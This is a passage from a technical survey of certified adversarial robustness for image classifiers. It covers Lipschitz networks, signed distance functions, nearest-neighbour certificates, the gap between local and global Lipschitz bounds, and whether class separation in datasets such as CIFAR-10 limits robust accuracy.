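At an image of class y, the correct score is r and all others are zero, so the margin is r. Moving the input reduces the margin by at most the distance moved, so the certified radius is also r. The usual √2 rule, which does not use this bound, would give only 0.71r.

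*Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (Kontorovich and Weiss, 2014) describes the same geometry as a star with one arm per class. An input is a point on the star, where its label gives the arm and its margin the distance from the centre. Any path from one arm to another passes through the centre, where the margin is zero. The paper starts from the plain scores −dist(x, class i) and defines the margin as half the gap between the two highest scores, which makes it equal to the certified radius.

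For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, r is 0.106, or about 27/255. A training photograph of a cat gets a score of 0.106 for "cat" and zero for the other nine classes. An adversary with the usual budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can lower the "cat" score by at most 0.031, to 0.075, and cannot raise any other score above zero. The same holds for all 50,000 training images, so this classifier has 100% accuracy and 100% certified robust accuracy on the training set.

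The cut-off scores are all zero at any point farther than r from every stored image, so the classifier has no preferred label there. This drawback doesn't affect the theorem, but many new photographs probably fall in that region.

### The signed distance function

The score f certified only 5 for image D, although the decision boundary was 7.3 away. The signed distance function certifies the full 7.3, because its absolute value is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Its sign shows which side of the boundary the input is on.

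Béthune and colleagues base their result about arbitrary decision boundaries on this function. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any two-class classifier whose two regions are closed sets (each contains its own edge), some 1-Lipschitz function has the same sign as the classifier at every input in its domain. The regions can be arbitrarily intricate and need not be a fixed distance apart. In one experiment, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance function of a snowflake curve, a boundary with many sharp corners.

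The function is 1-Lipschitz. If x and x′ are on the same side of the boundary, the bound follows from step 1, because the function there is the distance to a set, up to sign. If they are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Their scores then differ by dist(x, boundary) + dist(x′, boundary), which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

For the signed distance function, the certificate is exact, not just a lower bound, because the nearest boundary point is exactly |f(x)| away. In ℓ2, the gradient of f has length 1 almost everywhere and lies along the line to that point. Béthune and colleagues conclude in Corollary 2 that the single step δ = −f(x)∇f(x) is an adversarial attack. Strictly, this step lands on the boundary, and any further movement across it changes the label. For image A, the score is 2 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the step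 is (2, 0). For D, the score is −7.3 and the gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), so the step ends at (4.16, 4.38), on the sloping part of the boundary.

An adversary can therefore break this classifier with a single gradient step. This isn't a weakness, because the step has to be as long as the certified radius, and an attack that took many small steps would need a total perturbation at least as large.

The signed distance function also achieves the largest worst-case radius among classifiers with the lowest possible error (Corollary 2). For separated classes, the paper's definition puts the boundary halfway between the two classes, so the worst-case radius is half the minimum separation. The result does not mean that each image's radius is as large as possible. For example, moving the boundary towards C would increase A's radius but reduce C's.

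For more than two classes, Béthune and colleagues give the class of the nearest image a score equal to the distance to the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. As with the cut-off scores, at most one score is nonzero at any point, and the proof that the score vector is 1-Lipschitz is similar. Their version also assigns a label everywhere except on the boundary.

The signed distance function is harder to compute than f, which needs only the nearest image of each class. For a large image dataset, the boundary has many flat pieces in thousands of dimensions, and the nearest piece may not lie in the direction of the nearest image of the other class. For the best classifier on the whole distribution, rather than on the stored images, nobody can write down the signed distance function, because the boundary depends on the unknown distribution.

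### Lipschitz extension

The construction is much older than research on adversarial examples. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Hassler Whitney, in a paper from the same year, are the usual references for a general theorem: a real-valued function defined on part of a space can be extended to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant. For values yᵢ at finitely many points xᵢ and a constant L, two such extensions are

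largest: minᵢ (yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖)

smallest: maxᵢ (yᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖).

Every other extension with constant L lies between these two.

The theorem gives a second proof for two classes. The function that equals r on X+ and −r on X− is 1-Lipschitz on the dataset, because images from different classes are at least 2r apart and their values differ by 2r. It therefore extends to a 1-Lipschitz function on the whole space, with a certified radius of r at every image in the dataset.

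The two formulas also show how much the data determine a classifier's value at other points. In the plane example, with values of 2 for A and B and −2 for C and D, both formulas give 1 at the point (1, 0), so every 1-Lipschitz function with those values must equal 1 there. At (0, 6), three units above B, they give 5 and −1. These have opposite signs, so the data and the Lipschitz condition do not determine even the label there. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the largest and smallest extensions to measure how strongly the known points constrain a prediction.

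Extending each coordinate separately does not keep a vector of scores 1-Lipschitz, but in ℓ2, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees an extension of the whole vector that does not increase the constant. Suppose every image of class y gets a vector with √2·r in position y and zeros elsewhere. Vectors for different classes are exactly 2r apart, no farther than the images themselves, so this assignment is 1-Lipschitz on the dataset and extends to the whole space. The margin at every image is √2·r, so the usual rule of dividing the margin by √2 certifies the full radius r. A 1-Lipschitz vector of scores can therefore reach the best possible worst-case radius under that rule.

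Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, applied Lipschitz extension to classification, with the aim of generalising support vector machines to any space with a notion of distance. They looked for the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that is at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other. The constant cannot be below 2 divided by the distance between the classes, because the function has to change by 2 over that distance. One function that attains this minimum is

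g(x) = [dist(x, X−) − dist(x, X+)] / dist(X+, X−),

which is Yang and colleagues' two-class function, sixteen years earlier, with 2r equal to the exact separation. They also proved that every training point is at least 1/L from the surface where the function is zero. Researchers would now call that distance a certified radius.

They also found that the distances to whole classes are essential, and that a weighted sum of distances to individual images is not always enough. Their counterexample uses the ℓ∞ distance, with the images of class + at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and those of class − at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Images of the same class are 2 apart, and images of different classes are 1 apart. From each of the four images, the distances to the two images of class + add up to 2, as do the distances to the two images of class −. Any weighted sum of distances plus a constant therefore has the same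 total over the two positive images as over the two negative ones, so it cannot be positive on the first pair and negative on the second. The function f separates the classes because it takes the minimum distance to each class before subtracting, which gives ½ on the positive images and −½ on the negative ones.

### Nearest neighbours and the charge of memorisation

The score f(x) is positive exactly when the nearest stored image belongs to X+. Its sign therefore matches the prediction of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Von Luxburg and Bousquet proved this for g and for the average of the largest and smallest extensions. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) starts from the same equivalence. Yang and colleagues write that their classifier only resembles the nearest-neighbour rule and differs from it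 on any finite sample. That is because X+ and X− in their theorem are the complete supports of the two classes. If X+ and X− come from a finite dataset instead, the two rules are identical.

Nearest-neighbor classification, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, thus comes with a robustness certificate that also applies to new inputs. If the nearest stored cat is 0.30 from a new photograph and the nearest stored image of any other class is 0.40 away, changing the photograph by a distance of less than ½(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.05 cannot change its label from "cat".

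A reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that such a classifier needs all of its training data at test time, which would be infeasible in practice or "contrary to policy". Yang and colleagues replied that they were offering a theoretical result, not an algorithm to deploy. The reviewer then raised the paper's score but kept some concerns.

The practical part of the objection is weak for datasets of this size. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million pixel values, which take up 154 megabytes at one byte each. An ordinary computer can compare a new image with all 50,000 training images in well under a second. For larger collections, *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) replaces the exact search with an approximate one, whose running time grows logarithmically with the number of examples but exponentially with the dimension of the data. Rules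 against keeping personal photographs would still be a problem.

The classifier merely memorises, but the theorem still holds. One example is enough to refute the claim that no 1-Lipschitz function can fit these labels robustly, and a lookup table with a smooth score is a valid example.

The proof does not depend on images with the same label showing the same kind of object. Even the randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels have a minimum separation of 0.125, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can fit them perfectly with a radius of 0.0625, about 16/255, which is twice the usual ℓ∞ radius. Nobody could learn to predict such labels for new images, so perfect certified accuracy on a stored dataset is no evidence that the classes are learnable. Von Luxburg and Bousquet had already warned that a search over all Lipschitz functions might overfit, and recommended choosing from a smaller set.

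## Local and global smoothness requirements

The distance-based score is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, but certifying an image only requires a bound on how fast the score changes within the certified radius of that image. Yang and colleagues require smoothness only in these regions. A 1-Lipschitz network must satisfy the same bound at every input, including the random noise that makes up nearly all of pixel space. If this stricter requirement excluded useful classifiers, it could explain why 1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate than ordinary ones.

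### Smoothness only near the data

For each image, Yang and colleagues limit only how much each score can differ between that image and inputs within distance r of it. Their Lemma 4.1 uses the usual margin argument to show that if the local constant is 1/r and the predicted class's score leads every other by at least 2, no perturbation shorter than r can change the label. The proof does not use inputs farther than r from the image, so the scores may change at any rate there.

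Requiring smoothness only near the images seems to leave the classifier a lot of freedom elsewhere. Suppose that images are single numbers, with a positive image at 0, a negative one at 2.1 and ε = 1. Let the score f be 1 up to x = 1, fall linearly to −1 at x = 1.1, and stay there. The score is constant within a distance of 1 from either image, so its local Lipschitz constant is zero and both images have a certified radius of at least 1. Between x = 1 and x = 1.1, however, the slope is −20, so the global Lipschitz constant is 20. Using only the global constant, one could certify a radius of just 1/20 = 0.05.

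The steep drop was unnecessary, because the function g(x) = 1.05 − x labels both images as before, has slope −1 everywhere, and certifies a radius of 1.05 around each image. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that such a replacement always exists.

### From local to global certificates

Let K(x, ε) be the local Lipschitz constant of a two-class score f within distance ε of x. An image x has a local certificate at radius ε if |f(x)| > ε·K(x, ε). Leino and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that if every image in a finite set S has such a certificate, then there is a function g that gives the images in S the same labels as f and certifies all of them at radius ε with a single global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε.

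The proof uses the lemma that any two images in S with different predicted labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and robustness would require it to have both labels. This argument uses only robustness, so the lemma also holds for robust classifiers without a Lipschitz score.

The function g comes from the Voronoi diagram of S, which divides space into one cell per image. Each cell contains the inputs closer to its image than to any other, and inputs on the face between two cells are equally far from both cells' images.

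1. Keep only the faces that separate images with different labels, and call their union B. This is the decision boundary of the nearest-neighbour rule.
2. For any input x, let d(x) be the distance from x to B.
3. Set g(x) = d(x)/ε if the nearest image in S is positive, and g(x) = −d(x)/ε if it is negative.

Apart from the factor 1/ε, g is the signed distance function of the nearest-neighbour rule. Its global constant K_G is therefore at most 1/ε. It remains to check that every image p in S is more than ε from B. Take any point z on a face in B, between images pᵢ and pⱼ. No image in S is closer to z than these two, so

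‖p − z‖ ≥ ‖pᵢ − z‖ ≥ ½‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > ε.

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, and the last uses the lemma. Hence |g(p)| > 1 ≥ ε·K_G, as required. (The published proof quotes the lemma here with ε in place of 2ε, which would be too weak, but the lemma as proved is strong enough.) The multi-class version uses Béthune and colleagues' construction, again divided by ε.

Given the lemma, the Voronoi diagram is not strictly necessary. The images in S are r-separated for some r greater than ε, so half the difference between the distances to the two classes would also work.

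The signed distance function of f's decision boundary also avoids the restriction to a finite set. It is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same labels as f at every input. Its certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, so no valid certificate for f, local or otherwise, can be larger. Limiting the global Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't rule out any two-class decision boundary, however steep the original score was.

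### Obstacles in training and computation

Leino and colleagues gave two reasons why this might not help in practice. Training may fail to find g, and even if it succeeds, the computed bound on the global Lipschitz constant may be too loose to certify anything. Huster and colleagues had raised the second concern earlier. f may also classify new images more accurately than g, which labels them by their nearest neighbour in S. The signed distance function of f's boundary avoids this, but it is hard to compute for a large network.

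To test whether global bounds could work, Leino and colleagues built GloRo ("globally robust") networks. These have an extra "reject" output, whose score is the highest value that any rival class could reach relative to the predicted class under a perturbation of length ε. Suppose a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 gives a photograph scores of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". At ε = 0.141 the reject score is 0.45 + √2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.65, which is below 0.80, so the network outputs "cat" with a certificate. At ε = 0.3 the reject score is 0.87, so the network outputs "reject". During training "reject" is never the correct answer, so the ordinary classification loss penalises any steepness that prevents a certificate.

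On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a GloRo network reached 58.4% certified robust accuracy. BCP, an earlier method that tightens global bounds with ranges for individual neurons, reached 51.3%. GloRo certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds, because it computes its global bound only once, while BCP took 5.8 seconds.

Leino and colleagues also searched for the steepest slopes in their networks:

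| Dataset | Computed bound on the global constant | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The bound is loose by at most the difference between the first two columns, and possibly by less, because the search may have missed steeper places. On CIFAR-10, using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, but those certificates would be invalid because 11.0 is not a proven bound. The difference between the last two columns comes from steepness away from the data, which the theorem shows is avoidable but training did not remove. The combined gap is far larger for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, whose computed global bound is in the tens of millions while the average slope found near test images is 96.

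### Training with local bounds

These gaps are the practical reason to use local bounds. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tightened the bound by excluding neurons that do not respond to small changes around a given image, of which there are many. If the input to a ReLU stays negative throughout the ball of radius ε around the image, its output stays at zero. They delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices, and the product of the reduced matrices' norms is a valid bound for that image. To make more neurons unresponsive, they also cap each ReLU at a learned upper limit.

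A toy network from their appendix shows how much this can matter. Its first two layers each multiply three numbers by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, then apply an activation that clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. The last layer adds the three numbers. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3 ≈ 15.6, but for the input (1, −1, 0) and perturbations of length up to 0.1, the local bound is 1. In the first layer, the first number is at least 2.7 before clipping, so it always becomes 1, and the second is at most −1.8, so it always becomes 0. Both stay fixed in the second layer. Only the third number can vary, and every layer multiplies it by 1. With an ordinary ReLU, which has no upper limit, the first number would vary too and the local bound would be 3 × 3 × √2 ≈ 12.7.

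Huang and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, using the same eight-layer architecture. MaxMin, one of the sorting activations common in Lipschitz networks, outputs the larger and the smaller of two values.

| Activation | Method | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | GloRo | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| ReLU | GloRo with local bounds | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% |
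| ReLU | BCP with local bounds | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| MaxMin | Orthogonal layers (Cayley) | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| MaxMin | BCP with local bounds | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Local bounds improved both kinds of accuracy, but certified accuracy rose by only two or three percentage points in the ReLU comparisons. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin helped GloRo more than three times as much. Most of the benefit of local bounds came from training with them. When Huang and colleagues applied their bound to a BCP network that had already been trained, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

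Local bounds take more computation because each image needs its own. For one layer, calculating the norm iteratively took 137 steps on average. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this work at test time by skipping images whose status was already clear. In their ReLU network, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were either misclassified or failed under attack. The remaining 13.8% needed a local bound, which certified about a quarter of them.

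### Larger global constants

Two years later, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) matched these results with a global bound in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*. They argued that existing losses make the Lipschitz constant too low and the decision boundary too smooth. On two interlocking crescents in two dimensions, their loss kept 100% certified accuracy at the largest margin the data allow. GloRo lost certified accuracy at that margin, and its boundary became almost a straight line at larger ones.

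Their method divides the score by its computed global bound K and then by a width σ, and feeds the result into the usual logistic function. The width is

σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p),

where the "slack" p determines how lightly the loss treats images on the wrong side of the margin. The rescaled score has a constant of 1/σ. At ε = 0.15, this constant is about 15 for p = 0.1 and 46 for p = 0.001, so less slack allows a steeper function. Because the loss divides by K, the network's own constant can take almost any value.

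On CIFAR-10, with the architecture from the table above, this loss gave 77.6% accuracy and 61.3% certified robust accuracy, slightly better than local bounds with MaxMin and with less computation per image. The network's global bound was 709, but the new loss removes the scale of the scores, so the figure comparable to GloRo's 15.8 is 11.6, which is lower. On most of the other networks that Losch and colleagues tested, the comparable constant rose. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, for example, it went from 7.4 to 11.6, and certified accuracy went from 59.6% to 61.4%. The evidence is therefore stronger for matching the loss to the margin than for large constants in themselves.

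LiST, the method that Chiron and colleagues published in July 2026, adjusts the global constant during training, though at any one time the same constant applies to every input. After each pass through the training data, LiST measures on held-out images whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. It lowers the constant if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10 the constant settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

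| Global constant | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% |
| LiST with an offset of 3 in the loss | 76.9% | 63.1% |

The network with constant 1 did worse than the one with constant 4 on both measures, but this is not evidence against 1-Lipschitz functions. Dividing the second network's scores by 4 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any label or certified radius, as Chiron and colleagues' formula shows. A better function was therefore available under the same constraint, but training did not find it because the constant was fixed at 1 without adjusting the loss.

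### Measured smoothness near images

Yang and colleagues measured how smooth ordinary and robustly trained networks are around test images. For n test images xᵢ, their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is

(1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞,

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within an ℓ∞ distance ε of xᵢ, and the ℓ1 norm in the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores. They estimated the maximum with a ten-step gradient search, so the true values may be higher and the results are not certificates.

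On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, the constant was 425.7 for standard training and 26.2 for adversarial training. It was lowest, at 13.1, for TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy, with the penalty's weight β set to 6. On average, a perturbation of size at most ε could change the scores by a total of up to 13.2 (the constant times ε) after standard training and 0.4 after TRADES.

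More smoothness did not always improve accuracy. When β rose from 3 to 6 on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 22.4 to 13.1 and accuracy under attack rose by two points, but ordinary accuracy fell by one. On Restricted ImageNet, the same change lowered the constant from 397 to 201, and both kinds of accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns.

The point at which smoothing starts to reduce accuracy depends on the network as well as the images. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both accuracies of a small network, while a larger network became smoother without losing either. A low Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness, because the constant measures how fast the scores change and robustness also depends on the margin. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients directly, gave almost the same constant as TRADES with β = 1 (28.5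 and 28.0) but about half the accuracy under attack.

### Local and global bounds in 2026

Most researchers who build certified Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 perturbations now use global constraints. According to Brau and colleagues, they usually do this by stacking 1-Lipschitz layers. LipNeXt, which uses a global constraint, reaches 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training images, well above the 60.7% that Huang and colleagues reached with local bounds. LipNeXt is a much newer design, so the comparison is not controlled, but global constraints have clearly not stopped progress.

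Researchers have also found global bounds that are tighter than the product of layer norms. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* recommends these for training, arguing that local bounds are too slow. Its method uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For example, adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms in the one-dimensional layer h(x) = x − ReLU(x) gives a bound of 2. Rewriting the layer as ½x − (ReLU(x) − ½x) gives two terms whose slopes are at most ½ in absolute value, so the bound drops to 1, which is the layer's exact Lipschitz constant.

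Local bounds remain useful for checking networks after training. In the experiments of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), proven local constants gave an average certified radius 6.14 times the radius from a trivial bound. Local bounds also matter more in ℓ∞, where Leino and colleagues found the product of layer norms too loose. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses local constants in that norm and notes that computing them exactly is NP-complete, so practical methods must use upper bounds.

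The two approaches can also be combined. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) studies networks that encode data for noisy channels. It first trains a network with a GloRo-style penalty on its global Lipschitz constant, then uses bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, to certify how far the output can move under a given perturbation.

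## Whether a separated sample implies a separated distribution

Yang and colleagues' theorem yields a robust classifier for new images only if the supports of the classes are separated, but they measured separation only in finite samples. They wrote that their results "do not imply perfect distributional accuracy and robustness", but argued that close pairs from different classes must be rare because the test sets contain none.

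### What a test set without close pairs can show

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class. If more than 0.03% of all new images did, a test set of this size would have a more than 95% chance of containing at least one. It is therefore very rare for a new image to lie that close to any of the 50,000 training images from another class.

A robust classifier for the whole distribution also has to handle pairs in which neither image is in the training set. Suppose two random images from different classes have a one in 10¹⁵ chance of lying within 2ε of each other. The 450 million test-train pairs with different labels would almost certainly include no such pair. But if the distribution can produce 10³⁰ different images, each would have about 10¹⁵ close neighbours in other classes.

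As an extreme example, suppose that every image is pure noise, with 3,072 independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels chosen at random. The classes overlap completely, and no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on new images. Two such images lie within an ℓ∞ distance t of each other with probability (1 − (1 − t)²)³⁰⁷², because all 3,072 pairs of values must differ by at most t. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart, farther than the 0.737 separation in MNIST.

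The lowest possible error computed from a sample, as in Bhagoji and colleagues' method, has a similar bias. On average, the best classifier for the distribution has the same error on a sample as on the distribution, but another classifier may do better on that particular sample. The lowest possible error on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest possible error on the distribution. Ruling out close pairs by sampling alone would require a training image near almost every possible image, and the number of images in Prach and Lampert's covering argument grows exponentially with the number of pixel values per image.

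### Separation with shuffled labels

Yang and colleagues also measured the distances after giving the images random labels.

| Dataset | 2ε | Train-train minimum, true labels | Train-train minimum, random labels | Test-train minimum, random labels | Train-train mean, true labels | Train-train mean, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.290 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
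| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both minimum distances stay above 2ε even with random labels, so a robust classifier can fit those labels too. But the distribution behind the randomly labelled images is not separated at all, because the same image can have any of the ten labels. The classes can therefore overlap completely even when the training set is separated and the test set has no close pairs.

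The separation of Restricted ImageNet drops to zero under random labelling because the dataset contains repeated photographs, and some of the copies receive different labels. The minimum separation in SVHN is 0.012, or about three grey levels, so SVHN probably contains near-copies.

The larger minimum under the true labels is still evidence that labels are related to distance. With ten classes, nine out of ten pairs get different random labels, so the random-label minimum is roughly the distance between the two closest images of any kind. Some MNIST digits are only about 0.231 apart, but all pairs closer than 0.737 have the same true label. If labels were unrelated to distance, about 90% of those pairs would have different labels. Yang and colleagues concluded that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class, and the evidence for this is good on MNIST.

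The evidence for a separated distribution is weaker for CIFAR-10. The pairs of images between 0.125 and 0.212 apart all share a label, but there may be only a few of them, such as near-copies of one photograph. The mean distance from an image to the nearest image of another class describes typical images better, and random labels would change it by only 0.003, which is less than one grey level. Most of this distance comes from how sparsely 50,000 points fill 3,072 dimensions rather than from a gap between the classes.

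### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues give an example of a distribution in which the classes overlap. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature has a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

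With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which lowers that accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature remains 95% accurate under any attack with ε below 1.

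Tsipras and colleagues proved that for ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with error rate α has a robust accuracy of at most αp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and an accuracy of 99%, the bound is 19%, and the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The strong feature has the wrong sign in 5% of inputs. A classifier with a total error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of these flipped inputs.
2. In the other 95%, the adversary shifts the weak features to the distribution of the opposite class. The result is indistinguishable from a flipped input of the opposite class.
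3. The classifier assigns such inputs to the opposite class at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

Attacking the flipped inputs turns them into ordinary inputs of the opposite class. A classifier that makes all its errors on flipped inputs misclassifies them all after the attack, so they add nothing to the 19%. At 96% accuracy, the bound is 76%.

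Yang and colleagues answered that this distribution is not r-separated, because normal noise is unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes flipped. They added that the theorem requires ε ≥ 2r, where 2r is the distance between the class means in each weak feature. In their measurements, however, typical perturbations are much smaller than r.

The example does depend on overlap, because if the strong feature never flipped, its sign alone would give 100% accuracy at every ε below 1. The unbounded noise matters less, since the proof works for noise of any shape.

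The comparison of ε with r mixes two different distances. In the example, r comes from the class means, but for the image datasets Yang and colleagues measured the distance between individual images. Measuring a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution the same way would give a much larger number. Two inputs are close in ℓ∞ only if all 10,000 noisy features are close, so in a sample of 50,000 the nearest pair with different labels would be about 4.4 apart. That is 36 times 2ε, compared with 3.4 times for CIFAR-10. A distribution with a proven trade-off would therefore look better separated than the photographs, so nearest-neighbour distances cannot rule out that photographs resemble it.

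### Gaussian classes and the choice of norm

Overlap always limits robust accuracy, but it doesn't always force a choice between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, for which some linear classifier is always best. Suppose the noise in each feature is independent with variance 1 and the adversary has an ℓ∞ radius of ε. The adversary can move every component of μ towards zero by up to ε. Components smaller than ε become zero, so the best classifier ignores those features. The lowest possible error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the Euclidean length of the resulting vector.

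For example, let μ have one component of 2 and a hundred components of 0.3:

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary (uses all features) | 0.016% | 17% |
| Best at radius 0.3 (uses only the strong feature) | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Here the best classifier changes with ε, and robustness costs about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

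Against an ℓ2 adversary, the same linear classifier is best at every radius, because the noise is spherical, like the ℓ2 ball. Its error is 0.016% without perturbation and 0.05% at radius 0.3, and no other classifier does better on either measure. This exception is relevant to Lipschitz networks, most of which have ℓ2 certificates, but it may not carry over to photographs, which are not spherical Gaussians.

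### Evidence of overlap in real images

SVHN and Restricted ImageNet contain duplicated photographs with conflicting labels, which separated supports could not produce. Strict separation is therefore false for these two sources of images, unless one corrects the labels first. The practical effect of these conflicts depends on their probability. If removing images with a total probability of q leaves the classes more than 2ε apart, some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − q.

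In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that the unavoidable loss is large. They start from photographs whose labels are uncertain, such as one of an animal that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. In reply to Yang and colleagues, they cite CIFAR-10H, in which human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed about more than a third of them. This figure probably overstates the ambiguity, because an image that one annotator in fifty labels differently counts as much as one that divides them evenly.

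The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on a distribution without an adversary. Zhang and Sun put it at between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then estimate the lowest possible error under attack in three steps:

1. Estimate the probability density of each class by replacing every image with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. This is called kernel density estimation.
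2. Blur each density over a ball of radius ε, because robustness requires the neighbours of an image to have the same label as the image.
3. Divide the space according to which class is most probable after blurring. Count every input within ε of a boundary as an error, and add the expected errors elsewhere.

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the result is an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy. The best certified result cited rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave little room for improvement. On Moons, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset with a known density, the limit is 85.72% at radius 0.15, and a certified network reached 84.24%.

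The CIFAR-10 limit depends heavily on the estimated density. Classes more than 2ε apart remain disjoint after blurring, so the predicted error of about 32% must come from overlap between the bumps, which depends on their width. With only 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, the data reveal little about the true density between the images. The non-zero minimum errors that Pydi and Jog reported for augmented versions of several image datasets similarly depend on how they spread out each image.

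The calculation also gives the error of the classifier that is most accurate on the blurred data, but a different classifier may be more robust. In the Gaussian example above, the formula gives about 18% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 4.5%. The 67.49% is therefore not a proven limit, even if the estimated density is right.

A certified accuracy above 67.49% at the same radius would refute the estimate. The recent records of Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt, 73.2% and 81.7%, do not qualify, because their ℓ2 radius of 36/255 only covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.65/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence against the estimate. Its best network kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four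 attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Zhang and Sun's limit should apply to any classifier and become stricter as the radius grows, and this radius is four times as large as theirs. If the limit is correct, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. That is possible, since attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it seems unlikely.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker requirement that allows errors on a small share of the perturbations around an image. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the limit corresponds to strict robustness within a much smaller radius.

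### Perturbations that change the label for people

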